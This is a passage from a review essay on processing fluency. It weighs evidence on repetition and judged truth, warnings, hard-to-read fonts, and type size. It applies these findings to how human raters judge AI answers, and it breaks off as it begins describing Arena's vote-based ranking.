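| First | 70 | 0.65 seconds | 61% | 51% |
| Second | 149 | 1 second | 57% | 52% |
| Third | 98 | 0.78 seconds on average | 59% | 48% |

Time pressure did not significantly change the effect in any of them. The combined data were about 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it increased the influence of repetition, given the researchers' assumptions about how large that increase might be. Nadarevic and colleagues argue that this fits referential theory, in which repetition and knowledge both work through coherent links in memory.

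The experiments are less decisive about motivation. In the third, the researchers told all the students how important accurate judgments were and promised them feedback on their performance. Repetition still affected their answers, but since every student received this appeal, the experiment can't show whether it reduced the effect. Nadarevic and colleagues also mention their own unpublished study from 2011, in which instructions to be careful made no significant difference, and several studies in which people who enjoy thinking hard were just as susceptible as those who don't.

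Time pressure may also not have created the conditions that the dual-process theories describe. The time limit began only after students had seen a statement for three seconds or heard it to the end, so they may already have been forming a judgment. In the second and third experiments, which included some easy statements, hurried students were no worse than the others at telling true statements from false ones. If the limit didn't stop them from using what they knew, they had no reason to rely more on ease of processing.

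The two sets of experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Holding a string of characters in mind occupies a person throughout the judgment, which a short deadline may not do. The Portuguese reduction was also modest, and it has less supporting evidence than the repetition effect. Ease seems to act as a peripheral cue when people have arguments to examine, as in the exam study, but even a careful person has little else to use when judging an isolated statement about an obscure fact.

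### Careful raters who cannot check

Petty and Cacioppo point out that even highly motivated people may have to rely on simple cues if they are unable to evaluate a message. The time-pressure experiments show that effort achieves little without knowledge. Students in the unhurried groups of the first two experiments were told to think carefully and could take as long as they wanted. In the first experiment, which used only obscure trivia, students in both groups together accepted 61% of the false statements and 52% of the true ones. In the second, whether a statement was true strongly influenced students' answers to easy statements but had no significant effect on their answers to difficult ones.

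Asking raters to be careful addresses their motivation but doesn't give them the knowledge to check a claim. A careful rater without medical training can notice that an answer contradicts itself or ignores the question, but can't tell whether the dose it recommends is right. The rater may end up comparing how confident, detailed or well organised two answers are. Extra effort could even increase the influence of these features if the rater searches for cues more thoroughly, as the later versions of Chaiken's model allow.

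Knowledge is hard to separate from motivation in existing studies because people usually know more about subjects they care about. Wood and colleagues measured knowledge partly by asking what students had done for the environment, and those actions predicted opinion change better than the facts students listed. Students who listed the most may have resisted weak arguments both because they were better informed and because they were committed to preservation. The researchers also did not randomly assign students to know more or less.

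A better test would be to teach a random half of the raters the relevant facts and, separately, give a random half a strong reason to be accurate. All of them would then judge correct and incorrect answers in tidy and untidy versions. Among raters who weren't taught the facts, the incentive should reduce the influence of tidiness if carelessness is the main problem, but do little if ignorance is. The distinction also matters when researchers choose between experts and crowd workers to rate AI answers, since the two groups may differ in both knowledge and motivation.

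## Whether people correct for ease once its source is pointed out

Raters who can't check a claim might still judge it more fairly if someone warned them that its presentation could sway them. They would then have to give less weight to how easy the claim feels to process. Some experiments suggest that people can do this, and a few suggest that they overcorrect.

### The steps of a correction

Suppose a teacher is grading an essay from a printer that is low on toner. To correct for the faint print, the teacher has to notice that the reading feels hard, realise that the print is the cause, estimate how much it has affected the grade, and adjust the grade by that amount.

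Correction can fail at each step. People seldom pay attention to ease, and when they do, they may attribute it to the wrong source. Oppenheimer (2006) notes that they also tend to settle on a single cause, so a teacher who blames the toner for making an essay hard to read may overlook its convoluted sentences.

The third step is hard because the teacher never learns what grade a clear copy would have received. The result of a correction is:

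corrected grade = grade in clear print − actual effect of the print + estimated effect of the print

Suppose a teacher would give an essay 5 out of 7 in clear print, but faint print lowers her impression by 0.3, to 4.7. If she estimates the effect correctly, she adds 0.3 and gives the essay a 5. But if she thinks the effect is 0.8, she gives it 5.5, and the faint print helps the writer. Ignoring the feeling of difficulty would only bring the grade back to 5.

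Finally, adjusting a judgment takes effort. Oppenheimer mentions unpublished work with Benoît Monin in which people under time pressure discounted ease only if its cause was very obvious, while highly motivated people needed much less of a hint.

### Blaming the music

In a 1991 study, Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people to list either 6 or 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour and then rate how assertive they were. Those who listed 12 rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they found it hard to think of so many (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017, *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*). In a later experiment in the same study, participants who heard music they believed to be distracting rated themselves as more assertive after listing 12 examples than after listing 6 (Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli, 1998).

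People could produce this reversal without overcorrecting. Twelve examples are better evidence of assertiveness than six, so anyone who merely disregarded the difficulty would have given a higher rating after listing twelve.

People may also give ease more weight if they think something made the task harder. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes an experiment in which 28 undergraduates recalled examples of something and then estimated how frequent it was. Their estimates were lowest when they believed that an irrelevant factor had made recall easier, and highest when they believed that it had made recall harder. This pattern fits the theory, but 28 people are too few to show how large the effect is.

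The original finding about assertiveness has a mixed record. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. All but the assertiveness experiment succeeded. The project did not test the version with music, but if difficult recall doesn't lower people's ratings, they have no effect to correct for.

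The wider literature gives the effect more support. In Weingarten and Hutchinson's meta-analysis, the average effect on judgments closely tied to the recall task was equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5, or between 0.3 and 0.4 after correction for publication bias. In conditions meant to weaken or reverse the effect, it averaged about −0.36. One of the manipulations that clearly worked was giving people another explanation for how easy or hard recall felt, which in one study was the odd shape of the space they had to write in.

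But the feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the standard effect. For instance, people who have to list many examples may also think of more counterexamples, and blaming the music wouldn't remove those. *Ease-of-Retrieval as an Automatic Input in Judgments* (Menon and Raghubir, 2003) reports that once people have experienced ease, it continues to affect their judgments even after researchers have discredited it as a source of information.

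### Famous surnames and faint toner

Oppenheimer studied whether people discount ease without prompting. A surname that comes to mind easily usually seems common. In *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* (2004), he found that people did not use this cue when the ease had an obvious explanation, such as a celebrity with that name. They also discounted the ease of recalling their own surname. In a third experiment, which used people's initials, they discounted ease when estimating how common letters were.

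Oppenheimer later wrote that people in these experiments tended to rate the easily recalled name as rarer than the other, which he took as a sign of overcorrection. There may be another explanation for the ratings of famous names. Someone who can think of one celebrity with a name, but no neighbours or classmates who share it, has some reason to think the name is rare, however easily it came to mind.

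His toner experiment avoids this problem because both groups read the same essay. Twenty-seven Stanford students evaluated a personal statement for graduate school, printed either normally or with low toner. Those with the faint, streaky copy rated the author's intelligence at an average of 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for those with the clear copy. Their average admission ratings, on a scale from −7 to 7, were 2.0 and −1.8 respectively. Oppenheimer concluded that students had blamed the toner for their difficulty and then overcompensated.

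The intelligence result corresponds to a *d* of 1.09, which is implausibly large for a printer fault. With about 13 people per group, only an effect of roughly 0.8 or more could have reached significance, so any significant result would have looked large. The 95% confidence interval for the one-point difference runs from about 0.2 to 1.8. Oppenheimer also did not report asking the students how hard the essay was to read or whether they had thought about the toner. They may instead have read the faint copy more slowly and noticed more of its merits.

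The toner result is also hard to reconcile with the lower ratings in Oppenheimer's decorative-font experiment. Those readers apparently knew that the experimenter had chosen the font, yet they did not seem to discount it. Perhaps they never considered that the font was making the essay hard to read. Oppenheimer's explanation is that the toner was the more obvious cause. That may be right, but he had no separate measure of how obvious a cause was. Without one, the theory can accommodate either result, because the only evidence that a cause was obvious is that people discounted it.

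### Telling people about the font

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by naming the cause themselves. In *Preference Fluency in Choice* (2007), Novemsky, Dhar and colleagues described consumer options to people in an easy or a difficult font. Those who read the difficult font were more likely to put off choosing, as if trouble reading meant that the decision itself was hard. This did not happen when the researchers led people to attribute the difficulty to an unrelated cause. According to Schwarz, realising that the font was hard to read was enough to remove the effect.

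In three further studies, Novemsky and colleagues asked people to think of few or many reasons for their choice. Thinking of many reasons, which is harder, made people more likely to postpone the choice or pick a compromise option. Again, the effect depended on whether people had something else to blame for the difficulty.

As described earlier, the same kind of instruction stopped messy handwriting from affecting essay ratings. Naming the cause worked for two kinds of hard-to-read text and two kinds of judgment, with no reported overcorrection. Neither test measured whether people believed what they read.

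### Warnings about false statements

Nearly all the evidence on judged truth comes from experiments on repetition. Researchers have tried warning people that some statements are false, having them rate each statement's truth when they first see it, and marking particular statements as true or false. Ye and colleagues compared studies that used these methods with studies that did not. The table groups the same studies in three ways.

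| What happened when people first saw the statements | Effect of repetition (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated how true each statement was | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Only read or heard the statements | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Received a general warning | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| Received no warning | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |
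| Saw a sign that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| Saw no sign either way | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Saw a sign that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |

Nobody randomly assigned the studies to these groups, so we can't conclude that rating truth first cuts the effect of repetition by three quarters. Suppose that warnings do nothing, but that researchers who use news headlines are more likely to give them. The studies with warnings would still show a smaller effect, because repetition has less effect on headlines than on trivia.

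Ye and colleagues also estimated each difference while holding the other recorded features of the studies constant. The gap between rating truth and doing an unrelated task stayed at 0.32, although unrecorded features could still explain some of it. The 2010 meta-analysis of the same effect found a smaller gap, with a *d* of 0.45 for studies that asked for truth ratings at first exposure and 0.62 for the others.

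General warnings made no significant difference in the adjusted analysis, whether people received them before first seeing the statements or just before the test. But the data on warnings are poor, because Ye and colleagues could tell whether people had received an early warning for only 204 of the 366 effect sizes and filled in the rest statistically. A referee had cautioned in the paper's *Peer Review File* that many articles leave out such instructions, so counting them as studies without a warning would misclassify some. Ye and colleagues also point out that warnings may add little when people are already rating truth.

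Marking a statement as false had the largest effect, and repeated statements marked false seemed less true than new ones. This doesn't show that people corrected for ease, because someone who remembers that a statement was false has a good reason to reject it, however easily it reads.

The kind of mark also seemed to matter. Telling people afterwards that a statement was false changed the effect of repetition by −1.12, a source they knew to be unreliable changed it by −0.73, and wording such as "it is unlikely that" changed it by −0.57. Ye and colleagues present these figures as the effects themselves, but the effects would then average about −0.7 instead of −0.18, so the figures are almost certainly differences from statements with no mark. Labels changed the effect by only 0.04, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.38, but this result comes from just five effect sizes. It may also depend on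 the label, since one study found that "false" eliminated the effect while "disputed" did little.

### Experiments in which warnings worked

A randomised experiment tests the effect of a warning better than a comparison between studies does. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) had 220 students read 36 trivia claims for five seconds each. The researchers told about half of the students beforehand that half of the claims were false. Three to six days later, all the students rated those claims and 36 new ones.

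Across this and two similar experiments, the effect of repetition was more than twice as large among people who had received no warning. A warning given only after people had read the claims, before the test, had no detectable effect. Jalbert and colleagues suggest that an early warning makes people read more critically, whereas a late one adds little because being asked to judge whether claims are true already implies that some may be false.

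Most experiments on repetition include an early warning of this kind, often as a routine part of the instructions. If Jalbert and colleagues are right, the overall *g* of 0.37 underestimates how much repetition sways people who have not been warned.

Before the test in the first experiment, the researchers told all the students that they had already seen half of the claims, but repetition still affected their ratings. The students knew of a possible cause for the feeling of ease, but nobody had told them that it could influence their judgment.

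According to Jalbert and colleagues, Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg (2017) found that a general warning before the test did not reduce the truth effect, but a detailed explanation of the effect, with specific instructions for preventing it, did. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe the evidence as modest and note that the remaining effect was still significant. People seem to correct for only part of the bias even when they know its source.

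### Judging accuracy first

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, studied claims about products with invented brand names. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 claims. For one group, 60% of the claims were labelled "Advertising", 20% were labelled "Study" and 20% had no label. For the other group, the "Advertising" and "Study" percentages were swapped. About a minute later, both groups rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones.

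Repeated claims seemed truer than new ones, regardless of how much of the material was advertising. Apparently, reading mostly advertising did not lead people to distrust the claims they found familiar. In a second experiment, participants judged the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and the effect of repetition disappeared.

Bell and colleagues compared reading with judging across two experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to read or judge, but their result agrees with the meta-analysis. It is still surprising, because in a 2020 study by Nadia Brashier and colleagues, focusing on accuracy eliminated the effect only for falsehoods that people had the knowledge to recognise, and nobody could have known anything about the brands in Bell and colleagues' experiments, which didn't exist. A possible explanation is that Bell and colleagues tested people so soon that they could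 remember their first verdicts and repeat them.

If so, the instruction made people consistent but no more accurate. Someone who wrongly accepts a claim the first time and sticks to that judgment will show no effect of repetition but will still be wrong.

### How long the protection lasts

Rating truth at first exposure seems to help only briefly. Ye and colleagues report that the benefit appears mainly when the test follows soon afterwards and is gone after about two days, even when researchers account for how well people remember the statements. In the first experiment by Jalbert and colleagues, early warnings still helped after three to six days. The two studies used different materials, so they don't establish that the benefit of warnings lasts longer than that of ratings.

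People may also discount repetition on their own if they remember seeing the statement. The referee quoted above argued that this is more likely after a very short delay, which would make the effect of repetition grow with time. After adjustment, Ye and colleagues found a smaller effect on the same day than later in the same week. But the effect with no delay was, if anything, larger than the same-day effect, so memory of the first exposure can't be the whole explanation.

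### Choosing an instruction for raters

People who run rating tasks have no reliable way to select raters who are naturally resistant to ease. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (2025), Calio, Nadarevic and Musch measured the effect of repetition on 166 people twice, about a week apart. A person's score in the first session barely predicted their score in the second, probably because the test was too imprecise to measure individuals. Raters who seemed resistant in a screening test could easily be no more resistant than anyone else.

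A general warning that some answers may be wrong is hard to justify as a remedy, even though it takes almost no effort to give. Such warnings have worked only when people received them before first seeing claims that they would later see again. Most raters see an answer once and judge it immediately, so a warning to them would be more like the late warnings, which had no effect.

Naming the specific cause has better support when the concern is presentation. An instruction might tell raters that tidy formatting can make an answer seem more accurate than it is, and ask them to judge only the content. The main danger is that raters might overcorrect and penalise tidy answers, much as careful students in the Portuguese experiment on colour contrast rated clear statements as less true than pale ones. A pilot could detect this by showing the same answers in tidy and plain versions to raters with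 and without the instruction. If the instruction works, the gap in ratings between the versions should shrink towards zero without reversing. The extra training that removed the typing penalty in essay grading also named the specific bias, but it involved much more than a sentence of advice.

Requiring an accuracy check before the overall rating is the easiest of the three to defend, provided that raters have something to check against. A separate accuracy score isn't enough, because raters without the relevant knowledge could still base it on how well an answer reads. Scoring content separately did not protect typed essays either. Raters should therefore have to compare the answer's main claims with a reference answer or an outside source, and record the result before judging anything else. No experiment described here has tested whether this procedure reduces the influence of layout, so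 it needs the same pilot.

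## Whether hard-to-read text improves learning and reasoning

Readers can be warned to correct for the effects of easy-to-read print, but a more drastic remedy is to make the print harder to read. Starting in 2007, several psychologists reported that people solve more problems and remember more when a text is slightly difficult to read. If they were right, a faint or ornate font would be an easy way to make readers more careful.

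### Why difficulty might help

According to this proposal, a reader who struggles with the print takes the struggle as a sign that the problem or lesson is hard, and so thinks more carefully. The same kind of misattribution can make statements in pale print seem doubtful, but here it would help the reader. Supporters often describe the change as a switch from System 1, which is quick and intuitive, to System 2, which is slow and deliberate.

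Research on memory gave the idea some support. Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that make learning harder at first but improve it in the long run. In *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)*, Oppenheimer, Diemand-Yauman and Vaughan (2010) describe an experiment in which people remembered a pair such as "bread : butter" better if they had to fill in the missing letters in "bread : b_tt_r".

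John Sweller's cognitive load theory gives reason to expect hard-to-read text to impair learning. People can hold only a little in mind at once, so attention used to decipher letters is unavailable for the content. This theory and the idea that difficulty helps learning may both be right about different tasks. Filling in "b_tt_r" makes a person think of butter, but someone can decipher grey italics without thinking much about what the sentence means.

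### Trick problems in a faint font

The best-known evidence came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 2007, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues gave the test to 40 Princeton students, half in clear black type and half in small, pale grey italics. Students with the clear type solved 1.90 problems on average, and those with the grey type solved 2.45 (*p* = 0.03). At least three bestselling books repeated the finding, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

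In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, including 13 of their own. The table shows the percentage of people who solved each problem. In the second problem, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a whole lake on day 48, and people have to work out when it covers half the lake.

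| | Original: clear font | Original: hard font | All 17 experiments: clear font | All 17 experiments: hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 80% | 75% | 42% | 41% |
| Machines | 20% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| Lily pads | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Average number solved | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

Among all 7,367 participants, the font made no detectable difference to the number of problems solved. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved in the hard font to 0.05 more, which rules out anything close to the original gain of 0.55. A single online experiment supplied 70% of the participants, but the result holds without it. In the other 16 experiments, participants solved an average of 1.57 problems in the clear font and 1.53 in the hard one.

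The original effect came entirely from the machines problem, which only 4 of the 20 students who read clear type solved. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if the students who read clear type had done as well, the original *p*-value would have been 0.36. The hard font probably seemed to help because the comparison group happened to do badly.

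Alter, Oppenheimer and Nicholas Epley suggested in 2013 that a hard font helps only people able to benefit from further thought. This restriction is sensible, since reflection doesn't help someone who can't do the arithmetic. To test it, Meyer and colleagues told participants in two experiments that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With this hint, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability. But before the hint, they had solved an average of 2.46 problems in the clear font and 2.45 in the hard one. The researchers also looked at scores on an intelligence test and on the mathematics section of the SAT, and found no group that benefited.

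The hard font slowed people down, from about 50 seconds to 53 in the four experiments that recorded time. But other researchers found that it did not make people less confident in their answers, as it should have if they thought the problems were harder. They also found that it did not widen people's pupils, which tend to dilate during mental effort. People may have needed the extra three seconds just to read the pale italics.

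The evidence that hard-to-read fonts improve other kinds of reasoning is only slightly stronger. Alter and his colleagues also reported that a hard-to-read font helped people judge whether a conclusion follows logically when its plausibility suggests otherwise. One later attempt to reproduce that result succeeded and four failed. Another team had found that people reading a hard font were more likely to notice the mistake in a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark (it was Noah), but Meyer and colleagues could not reproduce this. They did reproduce an effect of fonts on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they reworded the question.

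The 2007 paper also reported that difficult lettering made people rely less on peripheral cues when they judged a persuasive message. That claim would matter most for readers who judge an answer by its polish, but none of the 17 experiments tested it. However, the claim depends on the same supposed switch to careful thought, for which the trick problems were the most famous evidence.

### Invented creatures and real classrooms

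A hard-to-read font might still help memory without improving reasoning, because reading words slowly could be enough to help people remember them. Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this with 28 people, who had 90 seconds to learn about three invented species of aliens. Each species had seven features, such as its height, diet and eye colour. Some participants read the lists in 16-point black Arial, and others read them in smaller, grey Comic Sans or Bodoni. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, everyone answered seven questions.

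Those who had read the grey fonts answered 86.5% of questions correctly, compared with 72.8% for those who had read Arial, a difference of about one question in seven. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 26 percentage points for this difference, so the result is compatible with a very large benefit or almost none.

The second experiment involved 222 students aged 15 to 18 at a public high school in Ohio, where some teachers taught the same course to two or more groups. The researchers randomly chose which groups would receive slides and handouts in hard-to-read fonts such as Haettenschweiler, a heavy, condensed typeface, or Monotype Corsiva, which resembles handwriting. If a teacher had only paper copies, the researchers blurred the text by moving the page during photocopying. The students then took their normal class tests. The scores below show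 how far each group was above or below average, in standard deviations.

| Course | Normal materials | Hard-to-read materials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Placement English | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Honors English | −0.18 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Honors physics | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Regular physics | −1.13 | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Honors history | −0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Honors chemistry | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
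| All students | −0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Oppenheimer and colleagues report an average gain of nearly half a standard deviation (*p* < 0.001), which would be remarkable for a change of font. But their test treats the 222 students as if each had been assigned separately, when the researchers assigned whole groups. If one group had stronger students or a better time slot, all its scores would rise together. Treating the six courses as six observations gives the same average gain, 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 1.05. The average gain falls to 0.24 without regular physics, where the gap is too large to be a plausible effect of fonts.

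The teachers handed out the materials, so they also knew which groups had the odd fonts (one refused to use Haettenschweiler). This could have affected how they taught or marked. The school results give some support to the idea that hard-to-read text improves learning, but much less than the reported *p*-value suggests.

### Attempts to repeat the memory result

*Fortune favors the bold (and the italicized)* (Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan, 2011), the journal version of these experiments, drew a great deal of attention, and other researchers soon tried to repeat and extend the work. *Fortune is fickle* (Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede, 2015) examined a possibility the original researchers had raised. Grey Comic Sans is unusual as well as hard to read, and people pay attention to unusual things. If that explained the result, teachers should save odd fonts for the few points that matter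 most.

To separate the two explanations, Rummer and colleagues had students learn five lists, each about a different alien. Half the students saw one hard-to-read list among four clear ones, and the other half saw the reverse. If difficulty helps, students in both groups should remember the hard-to-read lists better, whereas if being unusual helps, they should do so mainly when only one list is hard to read.

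The first experiment in a replication of the 2011 study tested 63 students, who read from a screen at their own pace, and the second tested 58, who read from paper for 90 seconds per list. The font had no significant effect on what students remembered, even when the researchers combined the two experiments. A third experiment also found no effect. FORRT's *Fortune favors the*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of that study and records it as failed.

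These experiments differed from the original, in which each person saw only one font and had 90 seconds to learn about all three aliens. A benefit that appears only when people are short of time could have gone unnoticed. But the original researchers had recommended their findings to schools, and such a benefit would be of little use to a student with an evening to study.

*Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 25 articles with 3,135 participants. Hard-to-read material had almost no average effect on recall (*d* = −0.01) or on transfer, the ability to apply learning to new problems (*d* = 0.03). It did increase learning time (*d* = 0.52) and lower people's judgments of their own learning (*d* = −0.43). Xie and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect on recall across types of learner, material or experiment.

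In 2021, Weissgerber and colleagues pointed out several errors in the meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues. It counted one of Rummer's experiments as favouring hard-to-read text, although the results leaned slightly the other way. It made the opposite mistake with an experiment by Weissgerber and Reinhard, in which a hard font made no difference straight away but helped after two weeks. It gave another experiment's effect on recall as −0.64, but Weissgerber and colleagues calculated −0.14. They also found studies in the wrong categories and couldn't reproduce some figures because Xie and colleagues had not published their data.

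The conclusion about transfer still holds, since the critics rechecked it thoroughly and found it fairly robust. They did not recheck the conclusion about recall as thoroughly, and they regard it as doubtful. The average effect on recall is probably still close to zero, because the known errors are not all in the same direction and each has little influence. For instance, changing −0.64 to −0.14 would raise a simple average of 25 results by only 0.02. The finding that no particular group or material benefits is much less certain, because it depends on classifying each study correctly.

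The meta-analysis is also a slightly imperfect test of fonts, because its 25 articles include two on how smoothly a lecturer speaks and one on instructors' accents. Those three are relevant to whether difficulty helps learning in general, but not to the effect of hard-to-read print.

Researchers in Melbourne designed the font Sans Forgetica, whose letters slant backwards and have gaps in them, to help people remember what they read. News reports introduced it in October 2018 as a font that would boost memory, but independent tests were mostly disappointing. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* (Cui and Liu, 2022) cites two 2020 studies, one by Taylor and colleagues and another by Geller, Davis and Peterson, that concluded the font does not help people remember or learn. Later work found no benefit for proofreading or for the Cognitive Reflection Test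 either. However, Cui and two colleagues suggested that the font may help people remember words, though not numbers.

### Better results with single words

Such hints of a benefit are more common for single words than for whole texts. *Perceptual Disfluency and Recognition Memory* lists several changes that have improved memory in experiments, including blurring words heavily, turning them upside down, and flashing them briefly before covering them.

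Jason Geller and colleagues' 2018 experiments with handwriting produced some of the most consistent results. They had seven people write in cursive, then used students' ratings to choose the most and least legible handwriting. In the first experiment, 30 students read 99 words aloud, some in type, some in neat cursive and some in messy cursive. A few minutes later, they took a surprise memory test in which they had to pick out these words from a mixture of old and new ones.

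Students recognised more cursive words than typed ones, and the advantage appeared again in two further experiments. It lasted for 24 hours. It also appeared when the scripts weren't mixed, so the cursive words were not memorable only because they stood out from the typed ones. But people tended to remember neat cursive better than messy cursive, which was harder to read. This is hard to explain if difficulty itself improves memory.

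One explanation for the benefit is that readers who can't recognise a word from its letters alone draw on other knowledge, such as which words are common and what they mean, and this strengthens their memory of the word. That would help in a test of whether a particular word appeared earlier. It would help much less in a test on a genetics chapter, where students have to remember how ideas fit together and may not need any particular word.

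The harm that cognitive load theory predicts may also be greater for a whole text, because readers have to follow an argument. In a 2010 experiment by Miele and Molden, students who read a text in a hard font took longer, felt less sure that they had understood it and did worse on a comprehension test. Readers may also get used to an odd font after a page or two, and then it would no longer prompt them to be careful. Oppenheimer and colleagues raised this possibility because their school experiment lasted only one semester.

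The effect of a hard-to-read font may also depend on whether people expect a test. Someone who expects a test already has a reason to concentrate, so the font may add nothing. Geller and Peterson reported in 2021 that the effect of Sans Forgetica on memory did depend on whether people expected a test. However, Eitel and Kühl had earlier tested the same idea with a longer text. Students who expected a test learned more, but a hard font did not help them or the students who didn't expect one.

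Some studies of whole texts have found a benefit. French and colleagues found in 2013 that pupils aged 13 to 16 recognised more of a short text after reading it in a hard-to-read font. Eitel and colleagues found a benefit in only the first of four experiments with illustrated texts. When results vary this much, it is easy to find a feature that separates the successes from the failures by chance. In 2016, for example, Lehmann and colleagues reported that a hard-to-read font helped only people with a large working memory, but a later study did not reproduce this.

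*Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect* (2026) tests a more specific prediction, that hard-to-read text helps only when the material is simple enough to leave some mental capacity free. In the first of two experiments, 76 students read about communities of species in either short, simple sentences or long ones with several clauses. In the second, 74 students studied a diagram of ideas in genetics. Half the students in each experiment received material that the researchers had printed and scanned repeatedly until it looked like a bad photocopy.

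The degraded print had no significant effect on test scores overall. It improved students' memory of the simple versions in both experiments (*p* = 0.043 and 0.045) but did not significantly affect their memory of the complex ones. This fits the idea that spare capacity matters, but the evidence is weak because each combination of print and complexity had only about 19 students and both *p*-values are close to the significance threshold. In the second experiment, students also did not rate the diagram meant to be complex as significantly more complex than the simple one.

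Students could also take as long as they liked, and they spent much longer on the degraded material. The extra time alone may have helped them remember more, without any switch to deeper thought. When the researchers took time into account, students learned less efficiently from the degraded diagram.

### Larger type and the feeling of having learned

Ease more reliably affects how much people think they will remember. In 2008, Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel showed people words in 18-point or 48-point type and asked how likely they were to recall each one. People expected to remember more of the larger words, but they recalled the two sizes about equally well. Students use such judgments to decide what to study and when to stop.

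Chang and Brainerd (2022), in *Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory*, combined about 100 experiments on type size. Larger type raised judgments of learning by *g* = 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.43) and improved memory by only 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08). Larger type may therefore improve memory slightly, but people expect a much larger improvement.

People may expect to remember larger words better because these words are easier to read and they take this ease as a sign of learning. In a 2018 study by Yang and colleagues, people identified larger words faster, and this difference in speed partly accounted for their higher memory predictions. People also believe that large print is more memorable, and they may apply that belief without relying on any feeling of ease.

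Very large type helps to separate the two explanations. At a distance of 85 centimetres, people read type between about 17 and 161 points most easily, and find smaller or larger type harder. The table shows the results of experiments that compared sizes within and outside that range.

| Comparison | Effect on judgments of learning (*g*) | Effect on memory (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium type compared with very small type | 0.39 | 0.00 |
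| Larger compared with smaller medium type | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Very large type compared with medium type | 0.65 | 0.22 |

People were considerably more confident about very large words than about medium ones, although they should have been less confident if ease of reading were the whole explanation. The test is imperfect because this comparison also involved the largest differences in size, but the result is hard to explain unless people believed that larger words are more memorable. When researchers had told people that larger words were harder to read or remember, the average effect of size on their predictions was only 0.02 across six comparisons. Chang and Brainerd conclude that ease or difficulty of reading may explain the small effects of type size on memory, but not the larger effects on confidence.

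The effect on confidence may also be much smaller outside the laboratory. Nearly all the experiments showed each person words in different sizes. In the four comparisons where each person saw only one size, the average effect was −0.04, with a confidence interval of −0.41 to 0.34, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The effect was 0.45 for lists of unrelated words but only 0.16 for unrelated sentences and 0.03 for related ones, and neither sentence result was significant.

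### Polished lectures

A lecturer's smooth delivery can similarly raise students' confidence in their learning. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which the same lecturer explained why calico cats are nearly always female. The lecturer stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly in one video, but hunched over notes and spoke haltingly in the other. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but their recall was not significantly better. Ease of listening may not fully explain their higher expectations, since the lecturer probably also seemed more competent in that version.

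In a 2019 study, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in an introductory physics course at Harvard either to a polished lecture by an experienced instructor or to a class on the same material in which they worked through problems in small groups. Students scored higher on a test after the group work but felt they had learned more from the lecture.

The researchers suggest that students mistook the effort of solving problems for a sign of poor learning. If so, they made the opposite mistake to supporters of hard-to-read fonts, who expected extra effort to improve learning. Students working out a physics problem put their effort into the physics, whereas students reading a blurred handout put most of it into making out the letters. The study is weaker evidence about polish itself, because the two classes differed in much more than how easy they were to follow. Carpenter's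 videos are a better test of polish because they kept the words the same and changed only the delivery.

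## Formatting and length in large sets of votes on AI answers

Two AI models' answers to the same question usually differ in content, length and layout at once, unlike Carpenter's two videos. Public leaderboards rank models using people's votes between such answers. Developers can also train models on these votes, so anything that sways voters may affect how later models write.

The best-known source of votes on AI answers is Arena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It started as Chatbot Arena, under the research group LMSYS, and later became LMArena. LMArena has said it shares some data with model developers to help them improve their models.

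### From votes to a ranking

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength score, and the probability that A's answer beats B's depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B)

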